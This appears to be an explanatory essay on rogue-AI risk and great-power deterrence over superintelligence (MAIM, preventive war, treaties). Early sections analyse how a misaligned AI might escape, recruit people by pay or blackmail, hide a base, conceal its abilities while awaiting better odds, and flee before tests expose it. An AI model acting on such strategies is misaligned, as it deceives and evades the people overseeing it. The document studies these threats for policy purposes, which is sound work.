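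Replacing the chips would require the most complicated factories in the world, and AI can speed up the building of such industry only so much. An AI would therefore need either years of preparation before it could do without people, or people who did the work without knowing or caring whom they served.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could overcome this dependence even if they were no smarter than people. They could earn or steal money online and recruit human allies through pay, persuasion or blackmail. With this help they could set up a base that other people could not easily shut down, with their own servers and equipment, and build up their strength from there.

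His argument relies heavily on numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the same chips could afterwards run an enormous number of copies. If training took $10^{30}$ calculations and one copy needed $10^{14}$ a second, then

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years of work}$$

or about 300 million copies working for a year. Karnofsky thought that a hostile population of that size, with roughly human skills, would be a threat to civilisation even if no individual copy was a genius.

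Those copies would need the developer's own chips, and a newly escaped AI with a thousand stolen servers could run far fewer of them. Karnofsky's argument is therefore most worrying for an AI that has not escaped and is still working, apparently loyally, in its makers' data centres. It could use its spare effort to prepare a refuge at the company's expense.

The AI's base would also need protection. A warehouse full of servers in a law-abiding country is safe only until the police identify it. The AI could hide the base among ordinary businesses, which would limit its size, or find a government willing to shelter it in exchange for money, weapons or advice. Government shelter is probably more dangerous, because other states would then have to threaten or attack that government. If it had nuclear weapons, they would face the same risks as in attacking a rival state's data centres.

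### Why threats might not deter it

An AI with copies in twenty countries has no central target comparable to a government's capital city. Destroying one copy may do little to stop it, because the others would remain.

It is also unclear what an AI would fear. People can guess fairly well what foreign leaders value, but a rogue AI might care about a goal nobody had identified and be willing to lose every existing copy of itself to advance that goal. In RAND's exercise, the AI did not communicate. The players could not tell what it wanted and asked for experts who could explain its psychology.

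A threat also works only if the other side would fare better by complying. "Do not attack, or we will destroy you" would do little to deter an AI that expects people to delete it as soon as they find it, whatever it does. People could promise to spare it, but the AI would have to believe them, and many people would think it their duty to break the promise.

Governments may do better by making an attack unlikely to succeed. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI considering a takeover would be less sure of its plans if power stations had switches that only a person could operate, robots obeyed only authenticated orders, and societies could survive a long shutdown. This would work even if the AI did not fear death or punishment, as long as it cared whether its plan achieved anything. Such measures will not deter an AI that overestimates its chances, but they would still make its attack less likely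 to succeed.

### Whether it would hide, bargain or strike first

The philosopher Simon Goldstein considers this choice in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024), using a model political scientists apply to wars between states. War destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be some agreement both would prefer to fighting. Goldstein asks what could prevent people and an AI with roughly human abilities from reaching one.

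Misjudgement is one possible cause of conflict between a government and an AI. Each side needs a fair idea of who would win, but AI abilities are hard to measure, and people can't reliably read an AI's intentions from its inner workings. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An AI could attack too early because it overrated itself, and a government could reject a reasonable offer because it thought the AI was bluffing.

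Promises are a harder problem when one side is growing stronger. Suppose that control of the future is worth 1 to each side. The AI's chance of winning a fight is $p_1$ today and $p_2$ later, and fighting would cost the AI $c_A$ and people $c_H$. If people fight now, they can expect $1 - p_1 - c_H$. If they wait, the stronger AI will accept no deal worth less to it than $p_2 - c_A$, so people can keep at most $1 - p_2 + c_A$. They do better by fighting now if

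$$p_2 - p_1 > c_A + c_H$$

Suppose the AI's chance of winning a fight would rise from 5% now to 60% later, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting. People can expect 85% of the stakes if they act now, but at most 50% if they wait. The AI might sincerely offer them more than 50%, but nothing would make it keep the bargain once it was stronger.

While the AI runs only in its makers' data centres, the cost to humans of stopping it, $c_H$, is very small, because switching it off costs one company some money. The AI would therefore have little reason to reveal itself and ask for terms, since people could agree to talk and then stop it within 35 seconds. It would seem much better off doing its work, concealing some of its abilities and waiting for the more favourable odds of $p_2$. If it expected a new test to expose it, it might try to escape first.

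A misaligned AI that helps build a more powerful AI to replace it has to make sure that its successor shares its goals, which may be as hard for it as alignment is for people. According to *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an AI that thought this too risky might flee instead. This would be fairly good news, because people would then face an AI of about human ability with few resources, rather than a superintelligence that its makers fully trusted.

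An AI with copies around the world would be in a better position to negotiate, because removing it might mean shutting down the internet or whole power grids, which would make $c_H$ large. Rendall and colleagues' standoff, in which each side fears that the other will move first, would be most dangerous around this time, because the AI would be visible enough for people to hunt but perhaps still weak enough for them to defeat. An AI that understood its situation would probably prefer to hide or bargain until it could manage without human workers, since an immediate attack on the power grid would also harm its own chips, but a hunted AI might misjudge this.

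Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better and capping their improvement, which would keep $p_2$ close to $p_1$. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which he wrote with the legal scholar Peter Salib, proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts so that they would have something to gain from peace. This might work for an AI that remains roughly as strong as people, but it is much less convincing for one that is becoming superintelligent, because an AI powerful enough to ignore the courts would no longer need them to protect its property.

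A more modest step would be to make shutdown less final. In 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. An AI that expects to be stored rather than deleted has somewhat less to lose by letting people switch it off, if it believes people might switch it on again.

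## Whether a government would risk attacking a nuclear-armed rival

A government that shuts down a rogue AI on its own territory takes little risk of starting a war. If the AI project belongs to another nuclear power, an attack could start a nuclear war that destroys both countries' cities, and the attacker would risk this to stop a system that might never have harmed it.

### The case that rivals would attack anyway

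Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer MAIM both as a prediction and as a policy. They predict that great powers would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project while they still could, because the rival would either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. A state that expected sabotage might never make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the superpowers are already in this position. They were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expected MAIM to become the default as "nations wake up to this possibility".

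As a policy, MAIM is meant to make sabotage more predictable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) want governments to tell one another which kinds of project they would disrupt, begin with mild attacks, leave data centres unfortified and accept inspections. If a country ignored the early warnings and fortified its project, the others would know that its intentions were hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to inspections, because no wary government would halt its own development unless it could catch and stop a rival that cheated.

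American officials could accept the prediction of Chinese sabotage and still reject the policy. Instead of negotiating, they could bury their data centres and threaten massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call that alternative risky, but not obviously riskier than a world of sabotage without clear rules.

### Whether the threat is credible

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique of MAIM, and Mazarr restated their critique in 2026. They think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also use it to block an attack.

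Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI depends on enormous, poorly secured sites and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. The RAND researchers seem to mean an attack that cripples a country's whole AI industry, whereas this reply seems to fit an attack on a single training run, which is much more believable but would delay the rival for much less time.

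Even a believable threat might not deter a state from trying to build superintelligence. Rehman and his co-authors point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and its project costs 10. If sabotage would succeed 80% of the time, the project still has an expected value of 20, twice its cost. The government would do better by not starting only if sabotage would succeed more than 90% of the time.

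Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would have to spend money on defences and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as fully automated research. Unlike losing a project to sabotage, a negotiated halt also stops the rival. Delaney thinks if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own.

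Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which works because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, knows who launched it and expects devastating retaliation. They find most of these conditions missing for AI. They also argue that other states could deter the sabotage. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

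According to Hendrycks and Khoja, this comparison misses the point, because MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. A state would disrupt a project because it was dangerous, whether or not anyone could tell afterwards who had done it. They compare this to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Their reply shows why a state might want to attack a rival's project, but not that the state would risk attacking a rival that could destroy it.

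In his analysis for MIRI, David Abecassis set out seven conditions for successful deterrence and tested MAIM against them. The last column gives Hendrycks and Khoja's replies to him and other critics.

| Condition | MIRI's judgement of MAIM | Answer from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the dangerous result without crossing the red line | Doubtful: general progress in AI also brings dangerous abilities | Full automation of AI research is a workable line |
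| Rivals can see when someone crosses it | No: even developers can't predict a new model's abilities | Inspections can add to what spies learn |
| Governments can state the line clearly | No: progress is gradual and the line is vague | Vague lines can deter, and talks can clarify them |
| The threatening state is able to act | Doubtful: sabotage only delays a project | Sites are exposed and supply chains fragile |
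| It is willing to act | Doubtful for open attacks, though gradual escalation may help | Attitudes will change as officials grasp the danger |
| The threatened cost outweighs the prize | Doubtful: a delay is small next to world dominance | The threat can still slow a project and make it less reckless |
| The other side weighs costs and benefits | Unclear: uncertainty could make leaders cautious or desperate | States would prefer mutual oversight to an all-out race |

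Abecassis concludes that threatening the AI project alone is probably not enough to deter a rival. A state could also threaten other things its rival values, such as the rival's wider economy or armed forces. That would be a stronger deterrent but more likely to lead to a general war.

MAIM's plan for inspections is also partly circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But Abecassis points out that without inspections, a government can't tell whether its rival has crossed the line that would justify sabotage. It could threaten ordinary data centres until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would probably treat this as blackmail. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Hendrycks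 and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that MAIM would prevent a war.

### Why a declining state might fight now

The reasoning that Goldstein applies to people and AI comes from studies of war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon traced some wars to a commitment problem, which arises when two states can't trust each other to keep a bargain that both would prefer to fighting.

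Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) how a shift in power can cause a war even between states that fully know each other's strength. A rising state can offer generous terms while it is still fairly weak, but no court or police force can hold it to them once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Chinese leaders could believe an American president's promise never to use superintelligence against China and still worry about the next president.

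By the same condition that Goldstein uses, the declining state does better by fighting now if

$$p_2 - p_1 > c_D + c_L$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the leader's chances of winning a war now and later, $c_D$ is what fighting now would cost the declining state, and $c_L$ is what fighting later would cost the leader. Both costs are fractions of the value of what is in dispute.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 95%, a shift of 0.45. If the declining state will still be able to destroy the leader's cities, $c_L$ is far greater than 1, so the condition can't hold. The declining state can wait, because the leader will not dare to push it too far. If AI will neutralise the declining state's arsenal, $c_L$ may fall to 0.05. The declining state would then do better by fighting now if its own cost of doing so, $c_D$, were less than 0.4. If fighting now carried a 10% chance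 of a nuclear war three times as bad as losing everything in dispute, and had no other costs, $c_D$ would be 0.3 and the condition would hold.

The temptation to attack therefore depends mainly on whether leaders expect their nuclear deterrent to survive, but also on how fast power shifts. If the shift took 15 years, the rising state could dissuade its rival from attacking with a series of concessions, each valuable when it was made. If it took six months, the rising state could offer little except promises about the future. This is partly why Mazarr, who expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, is much less worried about preventive war than MAIM's proponents are.

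### When an attack would be worth the risk

The earlier test, that an attack must prevent more harm than it causes, becomes easier to apply if nuclear war is the only cost. If $p$ is the chance of domination, $f$ the share of that danger an attack would remove, $n$ the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war, and $L_D$ and $L_N$ the losses from domination and from nuclear war, an attack makes sense only if

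$$f \cdot p \cdot L_D > n \cdot L_N$$

If a government considers nuclear war as bad as domination by its rival, and an attack would cut the chance of domination by 30%, from 30% to 21%, then attacking is worth the risk only if the chance of causing nuclear war is below 9%. The table gives this limit for other cases, also assuming the two losses are equally bad.

| Chance of domination | Attack removes 10% of it | Attack removes 30% of it | Attack removes 60% of it |
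|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| 60% | 6% | 18% | 36% |
| 90% | 9% | 27% | 54% |

A government that thought nuclear war twice as bad as domination would have to halve every figure. Most citizens would probably reduce them much more, since they might live fairly ordinary lives under a foreign-dominated government but not in a destroyed city. A dictator who expected to lose power and perhaps be killed in either case might consider the two about equally bad. Under this test, a ruler can therefore take a risk that would be terrible for the country.

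An attack would probably remove only a small share $f$ of the danger, because it would delay the rival's programme rather than end it. If the government planned to attack again whenever the rival recovered, it would have to count the risk of each attack. Four attacks, each with an independent 3% chance of starting a nuclear war, would carry a total risk of about 11%. An attack might even increase the danger by persuading the rival to put its whole AI industry under military control. In that case $f$ would be negative and no risk would be worth taking.

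Milder attacks can be worth the risk even when missile strikes are not. Suppose a government puts the chance of domination at 30%. A cyberattack that removes 5% of the danger lowers that chance by 1.5 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile if it carried a 0.5% risk of starting a nuclear war. A missile strike that removes 30% of the danger lowers the chance by 9 points, but it would not be worthwhile if it carried a 12% risk. MAIM is therefore much more convincing as a prediction of cyberattacks and covert sabotage than of bombing.

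Leaders have sometimes accepted much higher risks than the 9% in the first example. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over bombing the missile sites, and he was responding to nuclear weapons that had already reached Cuba, a much more obvious threat than a training run would be.

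### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three premises and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | What it covers | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | The Communist Party would fall, or China would stop being a great power | 70% |
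| China attacks American AI development | The attacks delay it by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down | It gives way rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 42% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 17% chance that they would do so and the United States would still refuse to back down. It might then fight, or move its AI into better-protected sites and carry on.

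Delaney's second premise is that China would be willing to attack and that the attack would succeed. Delaney believes this mainly because governments take extraordinary risks to protect their sovereignty, and China knows that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments it disliked. But Chinese leaders would fear retaliation, and they might expect to catch up by stealing American models. Delaney also thinks that giving the first order to attack would be psychologically and institutionally difficult. A war over Taiwan would make it easier, because the two countries would already be fighting.

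In support of the third premise, Delaney argues that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A president could also present a slowdown as a safety measure rather than a surrender. But politicians might denounce any compromise as weakness, and officials might assume that China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence.

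The 25% is a personal judgement, and it leaves out the best outcome for supporters of MAIM, in which the United States holds back because it fears an attack and China never has to attack. By Delaney's definition, the second premise would then be false, even though deterrence had worked. Delaney acknowledges that expecting an attack might persuade Washington not to race, but does not count such cases separately in the multiplication.

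### How likely preventive war looks to others

RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash studied what might lead a government to attack over AGI. According to the AI research newsletter Import AI, they used four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well different forms of preventive action would work, what drawbacks those would have, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last matters because a government that expects to fight anyway has less to lose by starting early.

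In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

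The second finding is that the leading state might be more likely to attack than the state behind it, which is the reverse of the usual worry about MAIM. A state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, whereas a state without it would be relying on a forecast. The leader might also have better weapons and defences, so it could expect to lose less by attacking. By this reasoning, the United States might be more likely to bomb a Chinese project that was about to catch up than China would be to bomb an American project that was pulling ahead, and restraint by the weaker side would not be enough to keep the peace.

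Katzke and Futerman are much more pessimistic. They grant the assumptions behind the argument that America should race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rational rival would then treat an American project as a threat to its existence. All-out nuclear war would be just as bad for the rival as domination, but the rival might hope that a limited attack, especially one with cyber or conventional weapons, would not escalate. They cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which states that had fallen behind regularly attacked.

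They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways, each with a problem. Its rivals might fail to see the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might deceive them about its progress, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or China might stay close enough to believe it could still win, but then the United States wouldn't have enough of a lead to take time for safety work. Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If spies can steal the American work, the United States gains little from racing, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

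This disagreement with RAND is smaller than it looks. Burdette and Demelash found that an attack was most likely if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, particularly if they also expected the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. Katzke and Futerman assume much the same beliefs and argue about what would be rational for leaders who held them, but they do not show that many leaders do. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which using it widely matters as much as having the best model.

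Political leaders' beliefs about AGI could change quickly, though. Import AI pointed out that explaining its power to them might therefore make an attack more likely. But leaders who do not understand AGI cannot prepare for it or negotiate about it, and they may panic when they learn how powerful it is.

Katzke and Futerman also dispute that a race is inevitable. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If $x$ is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth $10x$ and racing is worth $1 + x$, so a state should hold back whenever $x$ is above about 11%. This low threshold depends heavily on how little a lone winner gains. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state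 would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, take a position between these views. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to avoid an unfavourable shift in power, and think a state might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. If it did, leaders could add data centres to their existing targets without having to start a war over AI.

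The historical evidence is mixed. In peacetime, no state has launched a preventive attack on the weapons programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons. But nuclear-armed states have occasionally attacked each other with conventional weapons and stopped well short of nuclear war, as India and Pakistan did over several days in May 2025. A government that wanted to attack a few data centres could cite that example, but it would also have to explain why its rival would accept losing a project that the rival thought its future depended on.

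### Russia and other nuclear states that cannot win

China might hold back because it hopes to catch up. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads but no realistic prospect of leading in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries in this position might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging rivals' projects or stealing their models. They doubt that American assurances of peaceful intentions would comfort Moscow. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since Russia has no other way to compete.

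Russia also has less to lose in any exchange of attacks on data centres, because its AI industry is already small and damaged. According to Katzke and Futerman, Russian military planners have recently suggested limited use of nuclear weapons. Russia could threaten this without attacking anything. In the auction of risk that Fearon describes, a state that expects to lose everything may be willing to accept very high risks.

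But an attack on American AI would remove less of the danger for Russia than for China, because Russia would still face a possible Chinese superintelligence. Suppose Russia saw a 20% chance of American domination and a 10% chance of Chinese domination. An attack that removed 30% of the American danger would lower the total from 30% to 24%. If Russia considered nuclear war as bad as domination, the attack would be worth at most a 6% risk of nuclear war, compared with 9% if all the danger came from the United States. Russia might also get access to advanced AI from China in return for energy, military technology or political support, which would be much safer than an attack.

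Smaller nuclear states would have even more reason to be afraid, but fewer ways to act on it. North Korea's arsenal is among the easiest to destroy, so its leaders might be the first to believe that AI had made them defenceless. They have little chance of stopping an American or Chinese programme with conventional weapons, although their hackers could do some damage. India and Pakistan built their missiles mainly for enemies much closer than the United States. Britain and France would probably seek a share in the American project, but even allies would be alarmed if they thought the project was about to slip out of control.

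An agreement between Washington and Beijing might not satisfy every nuclear-armed state. If the two countries decided to build superintelligence together, Russia might see a worse threat than before, because no rival would be left to balance them.

### Lowering the incentive to attack

Patell and Guest propose "restraint", a promise by the United States not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other countries' survival. The promise doesn't have to be fully convincing to help. A rival might think there was a 60% chance that such an advantage was possible and a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and be certain that the United States would then use it. The rival would then put the chance of domination at 30%. If American policy lowered the last figure from 100% to 50%, the chance of domination would fall to 15%, and the highest risk of nuclear war worth taking in the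 earlier example would fall from 9% to 4.5%. If the rival expected to catch up, the promise would also only have to last until it did.

The main difficulty comes after the shift in power. A penalty that would deter the United States today might do little to deter it once it was far richer and stronger, and even officials who stay in office may become more aggressive when total dominance becomes possible.

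The United States could not easily reassure China by spending money to show good intentions. An American government that secretly planned to dominate China would gain even more from avoiding a Chinese attack than a peaceful one would, so it would be at least as willing to pay. China would therefore learn very little from the spending. Public promises would work somewhat better, because breaking them would damage America's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States.

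The United States could make an attack on its rivals harder to order. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, including a covert one, and could demand fuller reports on secret weapons developed with AI. Patell and Guest point out that an earlier bill proposed a definition of war that covered combat lasting more than a week, which might miss a fast attack conducted entirely by machines. New rules could also alarm the countries they were meant to reassure, by suggesting that secret AI-developed weapons were coming.

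Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions they train their models to follow. This would be a useful signal, but users can still get models to do things their developers forbade. A foreign government would also want to know that the developer had no secret model without the restriction. And a model that refused to help attack another country might still invent technology that people could use in an attack, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

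The United States could put a large number of AI chips in escrow by placing them in a country it did not control and using them remotely for ordinary work. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This threat would deter an attack only if the chips were so valuable that even a government willing to conquer its rivals would mind losing them. The United States might also try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

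More speculative proposals include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically lock or destroy important American assets if the United States struck first. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. Delaney also doubts that any promise could bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage. But Delaney notes that even then the United States might have little reason to crush China, since a confrontation would divert resources from its own rapid growth and end profitable trade.

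Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, while the United States disperses, hides and defends its own. Frelinger and Mueller similarly put resilience ahead of winning the race. A well-protected AI industry is less tempting to attack because an attack would achieve less. But Hendrycks and Khoja would treat the same protection as evidence that a state was preparing a bid for dominance. It would therefore be safest for the United States to disperse its chips while its rivals still thought superintelligence was a long way off.

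## When governments would have to decide

The longer a government waits to act against an AI project, the stronger its evidence becomes and the less its action can achieve. The invented figures in the table show how these trends combine. The last column is the danger leaders perceive multiplied by the share of it that the best available action would remove.

| Date of action | Believed chance of domination or disaster | Share an action removes | Danger removed |
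|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 80% | 4 percentage points |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | 12 percentage points |
| Late | 80% | 10% | 8 percentage points |

Leaders would find it easiest to justify an attack at the middle date. If they thought nuclear war was as bad as domination, they could accept up to a 12% risk that the attack would cause a nuclear war, compared with 4% at the early date and 8% at the late date.

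### What waiting looks like in advance

The table slightly understates the case for early action, because each row uses what leaders would believe at that date. At the early date, they don't know whether the evidence will get stronger. If they put the danger at 5% now and their judgement is consistent, there is at most a one-in-six chance that they will ever put it at 30%, since otherwise 5% was too low. A plan to wait for the middle date is therefore worth at most a sixth of 12 points, or 2 points, compared with 4 points for acting at once. A plan to wait until the danger looks like 80% is worth at most half a point.

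The best time to act also depends on how much harm the action itself would do. Suppose a missile strike carries a 10% risk of nuclear war whenever it happens. A strike at the early date would remove 4 percentage points of danger and add 10. Leaders who waited would strike in only one case in six, for a net gain of 2 points each time, or about a third of a point on average. An early measure that removed the same 4 points but did harm equivalent to 1 point would be far better than either, with a net gain of 3 points. On these figures, governments should use their safest measures early and keep force for later, though even then it would barely be worth using.

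### How a fast takeoff removes the middle date

Waiting for the middle date is useful only if the evidence stays at the middle level long enough for a government to act. Suppose leaders need two months to agree on an attack and carry it out. If AI takes two years to become superintelligent, the evidence might stay at the middle level for six months, which is plenty of time. If AI takes ten weeks, the middle level might last only three weeks. Leaders who ordered the attack when they put the danger at 30% would then be too late for it to take effect before the late date, when it removes only a tenth of that danger. The attack would reduce the danger by 3 percentage points instead of 12, and acting early would have been better.

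In a fast takeoff, leaders have to act when the danger seems only 5% likely or wait until action hardly helps. They may not know which point they have reached, because AI progress has no obvious threshold. Governments could try to recover a middle date, when the danger is clearer and action still works, by planning in advance so that they can decide within days. They could also keep the chips where inspectors can reach them, so that late action still works. The main proposals differ in which of these measures they include and in whether they are based on the assumption that there will be a middle date at all.

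### A treaty that comes before the proof

Four MIRI researchers designed a treaty for the early date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using today's AI. The halt would have to start before any AI could automate AI research.

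The draft bans training runs of more than $10^{24}$ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, so nobody could legally repeat it. Members would also have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored building. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

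The two rules fit together. If an H100 manages about $10^{15}$ useful calculations a second, a hidden group of 16 would reach the ban after

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the legal limit for a training run in under three hours, too quickly for anyone to intervene, so the inspectors need to know where the chips are before a run begins. If a country expelled them and used that cluster for a run a thousand times the limit, the other members would have about four months to respond before the run finished.

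They would start with sanctions, visa bans and export controls. The draft also provides for disrupting a superintelligence project if needed, and Article XII allows force as a last resort. Against most countries, the United States and China together would have overwhelming power and might never have to use it. If one of them broke the agreement, the other would face the same nuclear risks as it does without an agreement. But it would at least have a clear warning, because everyone can recognise when a government throws out inspectors.

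Scher and colleagues argue that their proposed agreement should include every country and start soon. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Chips are also spreading, and the supply chain may become less concentrated. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if it took effect today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Their draft agreement also restricts some research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with each legal training run.

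The 5% in the first row is the weak point. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and many experts put the risk at around that level. An agreement that removed 80% of the danger would lower a 10% risk by 8 percentage points, but a government that put the risk at 1% would expect a reduction of less than one point. It would also have to give up useful technology and let foreign inspectors near its secrets, and the United States would lose its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They also offer a version that governments could introduce in stages, which seems more realistic because leaders could take the less demanding steps first and stop if the danger receded.

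### Planning and intelligence work

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, is mostly about preparing to decide. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already here, without forecasting when it will arrive, and examines the choices Washington and Beijing would face as they approached it.

Press accounts made the report sound more like a call to bomb China than it is. None of its nine main recommendations is to attack data centres. The closest is an exercise in which officials would work out when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. The report does discuss strikes, including strikes before China has AGI, but Stokes calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on the French technology site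 Developpez.com. In a passage Wilkins quotes, Stokes is more hopeful about cyberattacks, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

Part of the confusion comes from an online event on 3 September, a week after the report came out. According to 华侨网, Stokes said at the event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. That goes somewhat further than holding an exercise, but falls far short of recommending an attack.

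Most of the other recommendations would also save time later. Stokes wants the United States to track what goes into AGI and how well the most advanced systems perform, to talk to China about AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. He admits that American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organised to steal technology, so they could hardly start in the middle of a crisis.

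This kind of preparation is cheap, and it makes sense even for leaders who put the danger at 5%. If it cut the decision from two months to two weeks, it could keep the middle date feasible in all but the fastest takeoffs. But it can't make a bad option good. An exercise might confirm that no strike on China is worth the risk, which would be better to learn in advance than during an emergency.

Stokes is also less worried than most supporters of MAIM about what happens immediately after AGI. He argues that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth and power through specific, affordable uses, and might sometimes fail. He adds that AGI is less central to AI work in China than in Silicon Valley. If he is right on both points, an American president would have more time to decide than the word "race" suggests.

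### The reaction in China

Chinese media treated the report as a threat. The commentary in 华侨网 said that a think tank does not speak for the US government, but that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason for war. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might one day use them. In Kankan News' *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, attributed the idea to American desperation.

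These were the views of journalists and one researcher, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership thinks. But they suggest a risk of planning that Stokes's arguments leave out. If Chinese officials believed that the Pentagon was choosing targets, they would have good reason to scatter their chips and hide their best work. A strike at the middle date might then remove 20% of the danger instead of 40%, halving the advantage that the planning was meant to protect. Planning quietly would reduce this risk, but a leak would then look worse.

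### Resilience without a threat to strike

The AGI Rideout strategy avoids having to choose a date. The United States would protect its AI industry, develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, and try to keep its leaders' options open whatever course the technology takes. Frelinger and Mueller say the strategy is meant neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it. Their model is the Cold War, during which the superpowers' rivalry became more stable.

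A government can do all this without estimating the chance of disaster, which helps because the estimates differ so widely. It would still have to begin early, because protected power supplies and dispersed data centres take years to build. The strategy also doesn't remove the danger. These preparations would be of little use if a rival's superintelligence could defeat every defence that people had thought of, or if an American company lost control of its own.

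Mazarr proposes a broader version, Resilient Equilibrium. Besides promising not to attack each other's AI programmes, the United States and China would monitor each other closely, and the United States would invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, from cybersecurity to disaster recovery. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, in which peace rested on each side knowing that it could not get away with striking first. Under MAIM, striking first would be a standing policy.

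His argument depends on a long middle period. He expects AI to progress gradually and thinks many of its benefits would take further years of testing and manufacturing, so governments could adjust as they went along. He concedes that this could change if a sharp threshold appeared and one side faced the prospect of strategic defeat.

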